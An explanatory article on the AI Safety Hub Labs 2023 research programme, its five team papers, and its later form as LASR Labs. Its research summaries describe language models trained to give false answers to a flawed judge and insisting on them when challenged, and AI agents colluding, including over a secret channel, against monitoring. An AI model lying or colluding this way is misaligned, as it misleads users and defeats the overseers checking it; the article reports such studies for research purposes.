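# AI Safety Hub Labs 2023 and how it became LASR Labs

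## What was AI Safety Hub Labs, and how did the 2023 round work?

AI Safety Hub Labs was a research programme for people starting careers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Participants worked in small teams, each of which spent a few months on one research question with a more experienced researcher as supervisor and tried to turn the result into a paper. AI Safety Hub, a young organisation that wanted to bring more people into the field, ran the programme. The summer 2023 round (Labs 2023) had five teams and 22 participants, lasted 12 weeks and was unpaid.

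Since 2024 the programme has run in London as London AI Safety Research Labs, or LASR Labs. (The UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research is separate but has the same acronym.) It is still running, with a full-time round from 11 January to 9 April 2027 advertised in *LASR Labs Winter 2027 applications are open*.

### Why newcomers want a supervised project

To get a job, aspiring safety researchers have to show that they can do research, which is hard if they have never done any. A supervisor helps most with judging whether a question is worth three months of work, which is what beginners are worst at. Researchers call this ability research taste, and the organisers of Labs later wrote that it often takes many years to develop.

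Apprenticeships of this kind used to be scarce. In *April 2023*, a payout report from the Long-Term Future Fund, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wrote that when SERI MATS was founded there were "very few opportunities for junior researchers to ...", and that many of those were informal arrangements that began with a cold email or a meeting at a conference. SERI MATS, which pairs junior researchers with established mentors, then drew many more qualified applicants than it had places for.

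By 2023, applicants had other options. AI Safety Camp ran online for three and a half months that spring, with teams working on projects chosen in advance. Some projects required no previous experience in AI safety, mathematics or machine learning, according to *AI Safety Camp Virtual Edition 2023*. The PIBBSS fellowship took people with expertise in other fields. In *Retrospective*, their account of the 2023 round, the organisers said the fellowship offered contact with mentors and peers, and a chance to make "legible progress" on a promising line of research.

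Legible work mostly means a paper, and papers go through different levels of review. A preprint is a paper that a team posts publicly before, or without, peer review, so it shows little more than that the team finished something. A workshop paper has passed review for a smaller event attached to a conference. The standard is usually lower than at the conference itself, and the work is often still in progress. A main conference paper has passed review for the main programme of a conference such as NeurIPS or ICLR, two of the largest in machine learning. The same work can go through all three stages. A team might post a preprint in October, present it at a workshop in December and submit a longer version to a main conference the next year.

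### From paid internships to an unpaid summer

The first funding came in June 2022. Bergal and colleagues record that the Long-Term Future Fund awarded Julia Karbing $60,000 to pay for internships in which promising Oxford students would try out supervised AI safety projects. The later program kept most of this idea but dropped the pay and the restriction to Oxford.

Larger support came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. It recommended two grants totalling $203,959 to AI Safety Hub, which it described as a new organisation under Karbing's direction that would work on "movement building" in AI safety. These grants were for initial development costs and hiring contractors, so they were start-up funding for the organisation rather than the budget of Labs. A further grant of £37,359 (about $47,359) was for the programme itself, which Open Philanthropy called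 "Safety Labs" and said would match students with mentors while the students did research. Open Philanthropy gave no date for this grant but said it followed support in September 2022.

There was probably at least one round before summer 2023. When recruiting for 2024, the organisers listed topics from "previous rounds". One of these, concept extrapolation (how an AI system should extend a concept to situations unlike its training), matches none of the five Labs 2023 projects. The organisers also wrote that "this summer's programme" was unpaid because of funding constraints, which suggests that earlier rounds were paid, though they did not say so.

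The sums involved make the constraint plausible. If the whole £37,359 had gone to the 22 participants of 2023, each would have received about £1,700 for 12 weeks, with nothing left for staff or computing. *LASR Labs* (Robertson, 2024), a recruiting notice for a later round, advertised pay of £11,000 per person. At that rate, 22 people would have cost £242,000, more than six times the grant. Money was also getting tighter across the field. Bergal and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022 because less funding was available, and that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. The timing is consistent with a link between this squeeze and the unpaid summer, though neither the fund nor the organisers made that connection.

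Participants were unpaid, which must have affected who could take part. A student with a free summer or someone with savings can give up 12 weeks much more easily than someone who has rent to cover and a job to leave. The organisers let people work part-time, which would have helped, but they published nothing about who applied or who turned down a place.

### The design of the 2023 round

Each project was meant to have three to five participants and one supervisor, with AI Safety Hub managing the whole program. Two teams ended up with five members and three with four. Most projects involved reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by rewarding their actions.

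| Project | Supervisor | Participants | Status in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception by language models | Francis Rhys Ward | 5 | Under review |
| Collusion between AI agents that learn | Lewis Hammond | 4 | Accepted to a NeurIPS workshop |
| Contrast-consistent search, a method for finding what a language model represents as true | Nandi Schoots | 4 | Accepted to a NeurIPS workshop |
| Ways of specifying goals in reinforcement learning | Joar Skalse | 4 | Under review |
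| Which features a language model relies on after reinforcement learning | Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea | 5 | Accepted to a NeurIPS workshop |

The organisers set a modest goal, a preprint in the style of a machine learning conference or workshop paper. A team could meet it without passing peer review. That seems sensible for a 12-week programme, because teams cannot control the reviewing schedule.

Participants could work full-time or half-time over the twelve weeks, but the organisers did not say how many chose each, so outsiders can't work out how much effort a paper took. If all 22 people had worked full-time, the round would have used 264 person-weeks of labour, or about 53 per paper. If all had worked half-time, it would have used half that.

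The only evidence of how well participants were matched to projects is one sentence in the organisers' announcement of the 2024 round, written the following spring. They told applicants that every 2023 participant had got one of their top-rated projects. The organisers did not define "top-rated", and with five projects on offer, this would not be hard to achieve if the term covered a person's first two or three choices. In the same announcement, they said that 2024 participants would study about a dozen possible projects in the first week before stating preferences, but there is no evidence that the 2023 teams formed that way.

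### Who did what in a team

The organisers described the supervisors as "more senior" researchers, but at least one was probably still a doctoral student that summer. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants table lists a January 2023 award to Ward towards a PhD in AI safety. Not all the participants were beginners. In November 2022 the same fund had given Felix Hofstätter, later a member of Ward's team, $25,383 for six months of research on how AI systems might manipulate people. In some teams, the supervisor may have had only a few more years of experience than the participants.

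The supervisors' main contribution seems to have been a starting point. Ward had already published a formal definition of deception in AI systems, and his team set out to test language models against similar ideas. Skalse had co-written a paper on goals that ordinary reward functions cannot express. His team's paper, *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023), extends several definitions from that work and compares 17 ways of specifying a goal. The other two teams whose starting points are clear worked from outside research. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) examines a method that another group had published in 2022, and *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues,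 2023) adapts a 2021 experiment by changing the training method. So at least four of the five teams began with somebody else's definitions or set-up and asked a follow-up question. This pattern is inferred from the papers, and no organiser stated it as a rule, but it would partly explain how groups of relative newcomers produced manuscripts so quickly.

The participants appear to have done most of the work from there. In machine learning, a paper's first authors have usually contributed most, and its last author is usually the supervisor. All three papers list participants first and Schoots, Skalse or Cirstea last. Subramani and colleagues credit three of the four participants equally and name one of them, Rohan Subramani, as the paper's contact.

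The organisers' contribution is less clear. They say they "managed" the projects but don't explain what that involved in 2023. Fry and colleagues kept their code in what looks like AI Safety Hub's own online account, in a folder labelled with a group number and their supervisor's first name, and they acknowledge the programme's support. Cruz and colleagues thank the organisers for "all of their hard work".

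Charlie Griffin was almost certainly an organiser who also did research with two of the teams. He is an author of two of the five papers, those led by Cruz and by Subramani, and both list him after the participants and before the supervisor. The organisers' published list of people doesn't include him as a participant or a supervisor. His AI Safety Hub affiliation on the Subramani paper is weak evidence of his role, because all six authors gave it as one of theirs. His posts are better evidence. He published the organisers' retrospective on the round on 8 November 2023, and the calls for applicants to LASR Labs in 2024 also appear under his name. The Long-Term Future Fund had also awarded him $35,000 in January 2023 for eight months of alignment work, part of which was "assisting academics".

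The plan was one supervisor per team, but two teams also had help from a researcher who was already involved on the programme's side and worked closely enough with them to earn authorship. This matters to anyone who might want to copy the programme, though how many hours he put in is unknown. The contrast-consistent search team got its paper into a workshop without him as an author, so his help was evidently not necessary for success.

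### What the organisers said afterwards

The 2023 retrospective is short and mostly describes the five projects. The organisers wrote that they had originally wanted to empower people to start working on AI safety research, and felt they had done so. They also said they were "pleasantly surprised" by the quality of what the teams had produced in just 12 weeks.

The second judgement has some support, since outside reviewers had accepted three teams' work at workshops by then. The first is harder to assess. Twenty-two people did AI safety research that summer, so the objective was met in a narrow sense, but in November 2023 it was too early to know whether the programme had started them on something they would not otherwise have done. The organisers were also using the post to look for supervisors and organisers for 2024. This is normal, but people who are recruiting don't usually dwell on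 what went badly.

For four of the five projects, they included a paragraph of limitations, such as the small size of the language models in one set of experiments. They included no such paragraph for the programme itself. There is no participant survey, and no figure for what the round cost or how often supervisors met their teams. Bergal and colleagues reported that the vast majority of SERI MATS fellows described a positive experience, but nothing comparable is public for Labs 2023.

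The organisers drew up their list of participants after the round had ended, so someone who dropped out might be missing from both the list and the papers. For the three papers by Cruz, Fry, Subramani and their colleagues, every participant on the list is also an author, but that doesn't show that everyone stayed to the end.

The organisers said they had chosen to keep the post short and invited readers to email them for more. No organiser, supervisor or participant seems to have published a fuller account since.

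## What did the five teams of 2023 find?

Four of the five papers passed peer review, three at workshops and one at a main conference. The exception was the paper on deception by language models, which made the most eye-catching claims and had some of the least finished experiments. The deception team tested models up to GPT-4, while the other two teams that studied language models used ones that were small even in 2023.

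### Looking for truth inside a model

A language model can output a false statement even if its internal state contains information about what is true. Reading that information directly would be useful because a model's answers are unreliable if it has an incentive to mislead. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to find that information without anyone labelling statements as true or false.

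The method uses pairs of contradictory inputs, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes." and "Are cats mammals? No." Researchers feed both to the model and record its activations, the long list of numbers that one of its layers computes for each input. They rescale the "yes" and "no" activations separately to remove the difference caused by the words themselves. Then they train a probe, a simple classifier that finds one direction in the activations and converts an input's position along it into a score between 0 and 1. The training uses no labels for which answer is correct. It pushes the two scores in each pair to add up to 1 and penalises giving both 0.5.

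Fry and colleagues showed that the trained probe classifies a question only by which way the step from its "no" activation to its "yes" activation points along the probe's direction, so true and false statements don't have to form separate clusters. They also advised against reading the scores as probabilities. On one dataset, the scores implied much higher confidence for a part of the model where CCS was right 52% of the time than for another part where it was right 98%.

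A large displacement is not enough by itself, because the function that produces the scores flattens out at both ends. Suppose the "yes" and "no" activations for cats lie at 2 and −2 along some direction. Their scores are 0.88 and 0.12. If they lie at 8 and 4, the gap is the same size, but the scores are 0.9997 and 0.98, which are almost equal. A good direction should therefore put the two members of each pair far apart and keep their midpoint near zero. The team wrote this trade-off as a new training target, the Midpoint-Displacement (MD) loss:

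L = (λ − 1)σ_d² + λσ_m²

Here σ_d² is the average squared distance between the members of a pair along the direction, and σ_m² is the average square of their sum, which grows as the midpoint moves away from zero. Training minimises L. Since λ lies between 0 and 1, the first term rewards distance and the second penalises off-centre midpoints. With λ at 0.5, the pair at 2 and −2 contributes −8 to the average, and the pair at 8 and 4 contributes +64.

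The team tuned λ once to resemble CCS and once for accuracy. They averaged results over five datasets and four sets of activations, two of which came from different parts of the same model. The last column shows cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Probe | Average accuracy | Cosine similarity to CCS |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.711 | 0.78 (between CCS runs) |
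| MD, tuned to resemble CCS | 0.718 | 0.63 |
| MD, tuned for accuracy | 0.756 | 0.38 |
| Main direction of variation in the displacements | 0.731 | 0.17 |
| Random directions | 0.639 | 0.02 |
| Probe trained with labels | 0.867 | 0.36 |

A similarity of 0.63 is high, given that the directions CCS finds in different runs have a similarity of only 0.78. So the MD loss seems to describe fairly well what CCS searches for. But a different probe reached the 0.756 accuracy, and its direction is much less similar to the CCS direction.

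The comparison of 0.756 with 0.711 is also unequal, because the team used the correct answers, or labels, to choose the best λ from a range of values. CCS was trained without labels, and its main attraction is that it should work where nobody knows the answers. Some of the 4.5-percentage-point gain may therefore come from the labels. Fry and colleagues acknowledged that their method needs labels to choose λ, and suggested looking for a way to set it without them.

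Other rows in the table are less favorable to CCS. The unsupervised probes don't determine which end of the direction means "yes", so the team took whichever choice gave the higher test accuracy. This helps explain why random directions score 0.639 instead of 0.5. CCS beats them by only seven points on average, and on GPT-Neo, an open model of the GPT type, it did slightly worse (0.551 against 0.560). Taking the direction along which the displacements vary most, with no λ to tune, gave 0.731. This supports the team's conclusion that the probes' accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs and depends little on the exact training target, though they would need more models and datasets to establish it.

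SoLaR, a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on socially responsible language modelling, accepted the paper. According to AI Safety Hub, the team described in a separate blog post attacks that made a model worse at answering questions but left CCS relatively accurate.

### What a model learns to rely on

The same workshop accepted a paper on how a language model comes to rely on one clue over another when both predict reward during training. This matters for safety because a model that relies on the wrong clue can behave well throughout training and fail later, when the two clues no longer coincide.

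Cruz and colleagues set up this situation by training GPT-2 to continue film reviews. In a task called "score", every prompt began with a rating out of 10. The model earned reward for positive text if the rating was above 6, and for negative text otherwise. The high rating was the target feature, the one that determined the reward. The prompts also had a spurious feature, the word "review" before the rating, which usually appeared only when the rating was high. A model could earn nearly full reward by looking for that word and ignoring the number.

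The team then varied the share of training prompts in which the spurious feature appeared without the target. These prompts are counter-evidence, since relying on the spurious feature gives the wrong answer. With a share of 0.05 and 1,000 prompts, 50 would have the word "review" and a low rating, 475 would have "review" and a high rating, and 475 would have a low rating and no "review". The team used prompts with a high rating and no "review" only for testing.

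They expected the outcome to depend on extractability, which is how easily the model can detect a feature before the new training begins. To measure it, they trained a classifier to detect the feature and counted the bits needed to transmit the correct labels using the classifier. Fewer bits mean the feature is easier to extract. They compared the target and spurious features this way for several tasks.

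Without counter-evidence, models did better on prompts where the features disagreed if the target was relatively easy to extract. For harder targets, the model needed more counter-evidence before it earned high reward on prompts that had only the spurious feature. It needed none for the easiest targets, but the share needed was 0.01 in a task called "film_vs_movie", 0.05 in "score" and 0.5 in "whitespace_count". An earlier group had found the same pattern in supervised training, where a model learns from correct answers instead of rewards.

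The figure of 0.5 is less reliable than the other two. On a prompt with only the spurious feature, the right response is negative text, so a model that always writes negative text gets full reward there without learning anything about the target. Cruz and colleagues suspected something like this in "whitespace_count", because with a lot of counter-evidence the model's reward fell sharply on prompts that had both features. On prompts with only the target, more counter-evidence clearly helped in "score" but not in most of the other tasks. The experiments therefore provide stronger support for the claim that models prefer easy clues than for the claim that enough counter-evidence will teach them the right one.

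The team also discarded training runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither feature, and tested only one spurious feature at a time. The largest model had 774 million parameters. One commenter on the AI Safety Hub post said the result appeared to support the hopeful hypothesis that models are more likely to adopt human values than to become deceptive if they understand those values before they acquire goals. That would follow only if human values were easier to extract than the alternatives, which nobody measured.

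### Seventeen ways to specify a goal

Both papers rely on a few experiments. The paper on goals in reinforcement learning contains only proofs and no experiments.

Reinforcement learning needs a formal goal, and the usual choice is a Markov reward. Each step gets a number that depends only on that step, and the numbers are added up, with later ones counting for less. Subramani and colleagues compared this formalism with 16 others. They treated a goal as a ranking of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. The team determined whether this holds for all 289 ordered pairs of the 17 formalisms, including each one paired with itself.

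Linear temporal logic and Markov rewards can each express goals that the other cannot. Linear temporal logic states a goal as a formula that is either true or false of a whole run, such as "never leave the room". Suppose that a robot has a fixed chance of leaving at every step. However tiny that chance is, the robot will almost certainly leave at some point in an endless run, so its probability of meeting the goal is 0. A robot that never leaves has a probability of 1. Markov rewards cannot reproduce this jump, because a tiny change in the policy changes the total reward only slightly. But if three policies and their environment are fully predictable, Markov rewards can rank the policies as best, middle and worst. Linear temporal logic cannot, because it rates each policy as either true or false, so at least two of them must tie.

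Neither formalism can therefore express everything that the other can, so the organisers' summary of the paper is wrong on one point. AI Safety Hub wrote that the results put all 17 formalisms into a "total preorder by expressivity", which would mean that any two could be compared. Subramani and colleagues showed that the order is only partial, because five of the formalisms (linear temporal logic, limit average rewards, reward machines, regularised reinforcement learning and outer nonlinear Markov rewards) can each express rankings that none of the other four can. The mistake probably came from the paper's own use of "total preorder" to describe how a single goal ranks policies.

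Because the order is partial, an engineer's choice of formalism depends on the task. If the order were total, the engineer could pick the most expressive formalism that current methods can optimise. Some formalisms can express everything that those below them can, but the team suspected that none of these is practical to optimise in general.

The main limitation is that the team did not work out which of the more expressive formalisms are usable in practice. Some results also depend on generous assumptions. For example, one version of multi-objective learning reaches its full expressive power only with a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 400 functions for a toy world with ten states and four actions. The proofs also consider only exact expression, so a formalism that could approximate a goal very closely still counts as unable to express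 it.

Subramani and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at ICLR 2024, which made it the round's only main conference paper.

### Collusion between learning agents

AI agents that learn alongside one another may come to cooperate in ways that benefit them at others' expense. Safety proposals that rely on one AI system to check another are vulnerable to this. In *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023) formally defined collusion for a broad class of games in which agents act over time and may see only part of the situation.

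They then turned to the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In any single round, each does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If the players represent two firms setting prices, cooperation is collusion and customers pay too much, even though cooperation is usually considered the good outcome in this game. The team designed three changes to the game, proved that they reduce collusion, and checked this in simulations with Q-learning agents, simple programs that learn from experience how much reward each action tends to bring.

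The definition is general, but the guarantees cover only this one small game. The team also left to future work the question of how much damage the interventions themselves might do. A regulator would need to know this, since an intervention could do more damage than the collusion itself. A NeurIPS 2023 workshop on multi-agent security accepted the paper as a spotlight, a distinction for selected papers.

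Researchers have since continued to study collusion. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (ICML 2025) proves that, under broad conditions, self-play Q-learners learn to cooperate by repeating successful moves and switching after unsuccessful ones. *Colosseum* (2026) introduces a framework for auditing collusion between language-model agents, including agents that collude over a secret channel in a simulated classroom.

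### Learned lying, and the paper that was not accepted

The deception team started from a definition that its supervisor had helped to write, under which an agent deceives someone if it intentionally causes them to believe something false that it does not believe itself. Applying this to a language model requires some way of telling what the model believes. In *Tall Tales at Different Scales*, Hofstätter, Ward and colleagues (2023) inferred beliefs from behaviour. A model's stated belief is its answer to a direct question. Its revealed belief is the one implied by a choice, such as recommending a banana over an apple to someone who needs potassium. It has an accepted belief if it acts as though it has observed something, and would have acted differently had it observed the opposite.

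The team first measured how consistent these beliefs were. Larger models, models trained to follow instructions and models given more computation when answering tended to be more consistent. On two-option scenarios like the one with the banana, the original GPT-3 did no better than chance, while GPT-4 with the extra computation was more than 90% consistent. These results were preliminary, based on 12 propositions with ten scenarios each, and the trend was uneven, with some instruction-trained versions of GPT-3 beating the newer GPT-3.5.

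The lying experiment used a judge, a model trained to mark answers as true or false. The team made the judge systematically wrong about fruit, then trained other models to give answers it would mark as true. Larger models learned to give false answers specifically about fruit after fewer of the judge's mistakes. GPT-3.5 also insisted on its false answers when asked "Are you sure?", although it had not been trained to do so.

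A false answer is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, and the team's evidence for that was weaker. In one example, they told a trained GPT-3.5 that apples have low potassium, and it answered that apples are known for high potassium. When they told it the opposite, it answered that apples are not a good source. It contradicted the information both times, so it was evidently using what it had read. But Hofstätter and colleagues described these cases as anecdotal and did not count them. In a test about the colour of bananas, one scenario suggested that the model believed its own falsehood, and another suggested that it did not. The trends they measured are therefore trends in false answers, which may not all be lies. The team argued for intent only informally and said they would follow this up in later work.

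Newer research suggests that these gaps are hard to close. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often placed bets that did not match their stated beliefs, and in many cases even the direction of the bet was inconsistent with them. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, showed that models trained to lie often did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that distinguishing strategic deception from simpler behaviour requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, and that for current models there may be no definite answer about what those are.

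By April 2024, when LASR Labs was recruiting its next cohort, four of the five groups had accepted papers, up from three. The new acceptance was the ICLR paper on specifying goals. That leaves the deception paper as the one not accepted, though the organisers did not name it. LASR Labs still reported four out of five when it advertised its summer 2025 round.

The deception team published its results on 8 November 2023 as a long post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and said they would also appear in an "upcoming paper". No accepted version of the paper seems to have followed. The organisers did not say in their later calls for applicants what happened to the submission.

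## How did Labs become LASR Labs, and what changed?

### A new name, office and host

In November 2023 the organisers were still recruiting supervisors for "Labs 2024". The new name first appears in a call for applicants that Griffin posted on 9 April 2024, so they chose it sometime in those five months. They described LASR Labs as the programme "previously run as AI Safety Hub Labs" and did not explain the change. The UK government did not launch its Laboratory for AI Security Research, also abbreviated LASR, until November 2024, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*.

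In the April call, the organisers also told applicants they would work at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for AI safety researchers. LISA opened in September 2023, too late for the 2023 teams to have done most of their work there. Its founders, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, argued that researchers are less productive alone and that ordinary offices suit them badly, because it is hard to find someone there who can fix a software problem or spend ten minutes criticising an idea. LISA's residents included Apollo Research, a partner of the UK government's AI Safety Institute, so participants who wanted a job would work near possible employers.

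Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit, now runs the programme, but no public source explains how it came to do so. When Arcadia announced its change of name from London EA Hub in January 2024, it listed its projects as support for student groups, introductory AI safety activities and a coworking space. It did not list LASR Labs, and it said it had no official connection with LISA. By October 2024 the programme was part of Arcadia's work. Good Ventures' *Arcadia Impact* records a grant of £1,256,600 that month for several Arcadia projects, including "London AI Safety Research Labs".

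LASR Labs and Arcadia were probably linked by April. Erin Robertson was the contact for applicants in that month's call, and Coefficient Giving's *Erin Robertson* describes her as a founder and co-director of Arcadia who ran LASR Labs there. By then she had been at Arcadia for more than a year. But she could have worked on LASR Labs before Arcadia formally took it over, and the programme's first large grant named LASR Labs, not Arcadia, as the recipient. Joe Hardie, the other co-director, discussed Arcadia's origins in an interview with Gergő Gaspar but didn't say how it acquired the programme. The organisers don't seem to have said what became of AI Safety Hub either.

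Open Philanthropy recommended that first large grant, of £230,010 (about $288,732), to support the "AI safety fellowship program". It was more than six times the funder's earlier grant for the programme. The grant probably dates from April 2024. Its page on the funder's website has no date, but Open Philanthropy listed it between grants to the World Health Organization and the University of Chicago, and Good Ventures, the foundation behind many of Open Philanthropy's grants, dates both of those to that month.

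Hardie later put Arcadia's core budget for the year at about $1.6 million, most of it from Open Philanthropy, and named relying on one funder as a risk. Two of Arcadia's seven full-time staff worked mostly on LASR Labs, so anyone copying the programme would have to pay for staff as well as participants.

### Five rounds compared

The table shows what the organisers reported after the 2023 round and what they advertised for each round from 2024. They also advertised a round for summer 2025 and ran one in winter 2026, so the programme, which used to run in summer, has had two rounds a year since 2025.

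| | Summer 2023 | Summer 2024 | Early 2025 | Summer 2026 | Winter 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 13 weeks | 13 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Team size | 3–5 | 4 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| Hours | Part-time or full-time | Full-time | Full-time | Full-time | Full-time |
| Place | Not stated | LISA, London | LISA, London | LISA, London | LISA, London |
| Pay | None | No stipend advertised; travel and weekday meals | £11,000, food and travel | £11,000, food and travel | £15,000, food and flights |
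| Visa help | Not stated | Letters of recommendation; participants got their own visas | Support with visas | Support under the Government Authorised Exchange scheme | Support under the Government Authorised Exchange scheme |
| Stated aim | Empower people to start AI safety research | Publish a paper that contributes to AI safety | Reduce the risk of losing control of advanced AI | Reduce existential risk from advanced AI | Reduce existential risk from advanced AI |

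It is unclear whether participants in summer 2024 received a stipend. In April, LASR Labs offered only travel expenses and free lunch and dinner from Monday to Friday. The Open Philanthropy grant probably came in the same month, so the organisers may have found money for stipends after they wrote the call. The round produced five papers, which suggests about 20 participants in teams of four. Paying each of them £11,000 would have cost £220,000, which the grant would just have covered. But no source says they were paid, and the first definite promise of £11,000 is in the call for early 2025, published in October 2024.

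The sum stayed at £11,000 until the summer 2026 round. LASR Labs raised it to £15,000 for winter 2027, which increased the weekly amount from about £850 to about £1,150. The organisers say the money covers living expenses in London, and they gave no reason for the increase.

The stated aim also changed. By October 2024, LASR Labs described itself in terms of the risk it wanted to reduce, and said it focused on "concrete threat models", or specific ways an AI system could cause harm. It later said that every summer 2026 project would focus on existential risk. Newcomers still get training, but the organisers now present the research as valuable in itself. This probably narrows the choice of topics. The 2023 paper on specifying goals didn't describe a particular way AI could lead to disaster, so a similar proposal might be harder to get accepted today, despite that paper's success at ICLR.

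### From application to submitted paper

Applications for the winter 2027 round closed on 20 September 2026, and the organisers planned to send offers in November.

1. Applicants send in a written application. Hardie described it as a CV and a few written answers, and said Arcadia had hired contractors to help read them.
2. They take a skills assessment. Hardie called it a coding test and said it was compulsory.
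3. They have an interview, after which the organisers make offers.
4. In the first week, which the organisers call "week 0", participants study and criticise a handful of possible projects.
5. At the end of that week they say which projects they prefer, and the organisers match them into teams.
6. Each team has 12 weeks to write and submit a paper. A preprint counts, as does a workshop or conference paper.

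About 500 people applied for one round, probably the one in summer 2025. If it had around 20 places, about one applicant in 25 got in.

Applicants commit before they know what they will work on. The organisers opened applications for winter 2027 before naming the supervisors, and the projects come later still, so anyone who wants to work with a particular researcher on a particular problem is taking a risk. Matching adds to that risk, because if seven people prefer a project with four places, three of them have to work on something else. The organisers reported that everyone in 2023 got a top-rated project, but they have given no such figure in later calls for applications.

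The organisers say they include week 0 because choosing a question is part of doing research. In the winter 2027 call, they wrote that two projects can be equally well executed and still "differ enormously in how much they matter". The choice of question therefore often affects how useful the work is more than any other decision. The organisers added that hiring managers at AI safety organisations cite research taste as one of the most important skills they look for.

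This is a good argument for practising the skill, but a week is a short time for something that takes years to learn. Participants also choose from a list that someone else drew up. One member of the summer 2024 cohort praised the organisers for finding mentors with "well-scoped projects", which means much of the hard thinking was done before the participants arrived. They learn more about comparing questions than about coming up with them. They also get little feedback on their choice, since nobody finds out how the rejected projects would have gone.

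The number of candidate projects fell from about 12 in summer 2024 to "a handful" for early 2025, and the organisers lengthened the round from 12 weeks to 13. The 2024 round had included a week for judging projects, which left 11 weeks for the paper. The extra week brought this back up to 12. The organisers may have found 11 weeks too short and 12 projects too many to judge properly in a week, but they have not said so.

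### What the organisers kept

The organisers have changed the money, the office and the host, but participants still work in small teams with a supervisor and try to produce a paper. The organisers say they use teams because a full-time group of three or four can bring more rigour to a question and because its members are accountable to one another. In 2024 they made accountability the only compulsory item on a list of support that included reading groups and career coaching. Accountability presumably worked the same way in 2023.

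Teams probably also make better use of supervisors, though the organisers don't give this as a reason. A supervisor with a few hours a week for one project can help four people at once, and the participants can solve many of the smaller problems among themselves. A participant in the summer 2024 round said that working in a team "allows for faster progress on our research". Another credited a "very hands-on" supervisor. The organisers picked these comments for a recruiting post, so they don't show how common such experiences were. The same post gives an average of 9.25 out of 10 for how likely participants were to recommend the programme, but not the number of respondents.

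Teams make it harder to assign credit. An employer reading a paper by four participants and a supervisor cannot easily tell who had the ideas or who wrote the code, which matters because the programme is meant to give people evidence that they can do research. Team members also have less freedom to follow a surprising result if the others want to finish the original plan.

The maximum team size fell from five to four. The organisers may have decided that five was too many, or they may equally have wanted to save money, because a fifth member cost another £11,000 once they started paying stipends.

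Keeping the paper as the goal gives every team a deadline and something to show at the end. In the winter 2027 call, the organisers contrasted this with programmes built around individual mentorship or open-ended exploration. Teams will probably favour questions they can answer in three months over projects that need a year or have a good chance of finding nothing, however important those projects are. The organisers don't discuss this drawback.

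### What they changed, and what it cost

The biggest practical change was that participants had to work full-time and in person. The organisers presumably wanted more hours from each person and easier contact within teams, though they never said that part-time work had gone badly in 2023. A team of four now has 48 person-weeks after week 0, compared with between 26 and 53 for the average 2023 team.

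The requirement excludes people who can only work part-time. Someone with a permanent job would usually have to leave it or negotiate three months off, and a parent may be unable to move to London. Pay makes the programme possible for people who could not have afforded an unpaid summer, and visa support opens it to more people from abroad. Compared with 2023, the new design probably lets in some people and excludes others, but the organisers have published nothing that shows which group is larger.

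Stipends also limit how many people the programme can take. £220,000 would once have paid 20 people, but at the winter 2027 rate it would pay 14. If the organisers had to choose between more places and better pay, they seem to have favoured better pay, perhaps because the people they want could earn a good salary elsewhere.

The programme also asks for more experience than it used to. Both of its 2024 calls asked for "at least some machine learning experience", but by the summer 2025 round LASR Labs wanted machine learning engineering experience. Hardie said that most participants were somewhat more experienced and that Arcadia wanted people who could contribute to the field quickly. Undergraduates still get in, as do people with doctorates in physics or chemistry who have never worked on AI safety. But a complete beginner would have a harder time than in 2023, and so might a strong theorist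 who doesn't write much code.

The supervisors now come from better-known institutions. For winter 2027 the organisers named recent supervisors from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and Apollo Research, along with one from Arcadia itself. One of them, Felix Hofstätter of Apollo, had participated in the 2023 deception team. Supervisors like these know which problems their employers care about and can recommend a good participant to colleagues. They also have other jobs, and may prefer projects close to their existing work. These benefits and drawbacks are inferred, since the organisers list supervisors' names and affiliations but not the hours they give to a team.

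The newest addition is guidance on using AI to automate parts of the research. In summer 2024 the organisers offered sessions to improve participants' machine learning skills, and pair programming, in which two people write code together. For winter 2027 they put "cutting-edge guidance on automating research workflows" at the top of the list of support. They did not explain why, but it fits with the remark about equally well-executed projects, which is new in the same call. If AI can write the code and run the experiments, people have more reason to learn to decide which experiments are worth running. The risk is that participants submit a paper without learning to do the underlying work, and then can't tell when the AI has got something wrong.

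## How strong is the evidence that the model works?

The organisers' main evidence is the papers their teams have published and the jobs their alumni have taken. The papers are easier to check because conferences list the papers they accept. The jobs matter more because the programme is meant to bring people into the field, but the organisers have reported only a percentage and a few employers.

### Publications by round

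Four of the five teams in 2023 got a paper into a workshop or main conference. LASR Labs reported that NeurIPS workshops accepted all five papers from its summer 2024 cohort, and that NeurIPS accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. Neither of the 2026 calls for applicants gave an acceptance rate for any later cohort.

In its call for winter 2027, LASR Labs mentioned three main conference papers at NeurIPS 2025, including one oral presentation, and a best paper award at an ICML 2025 workshop, but it didn't name the papers. The oral was *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), by a team from the summer 2024 round. NeurIPS's timetable lists it on 4 December 2025, in the session *Oral 4A Language Model 2*. In its call for summer 2026, LASR Labs mentioned the oral straight after the early 2025 acceptances, so readers could easily credit it to the wrong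 round.

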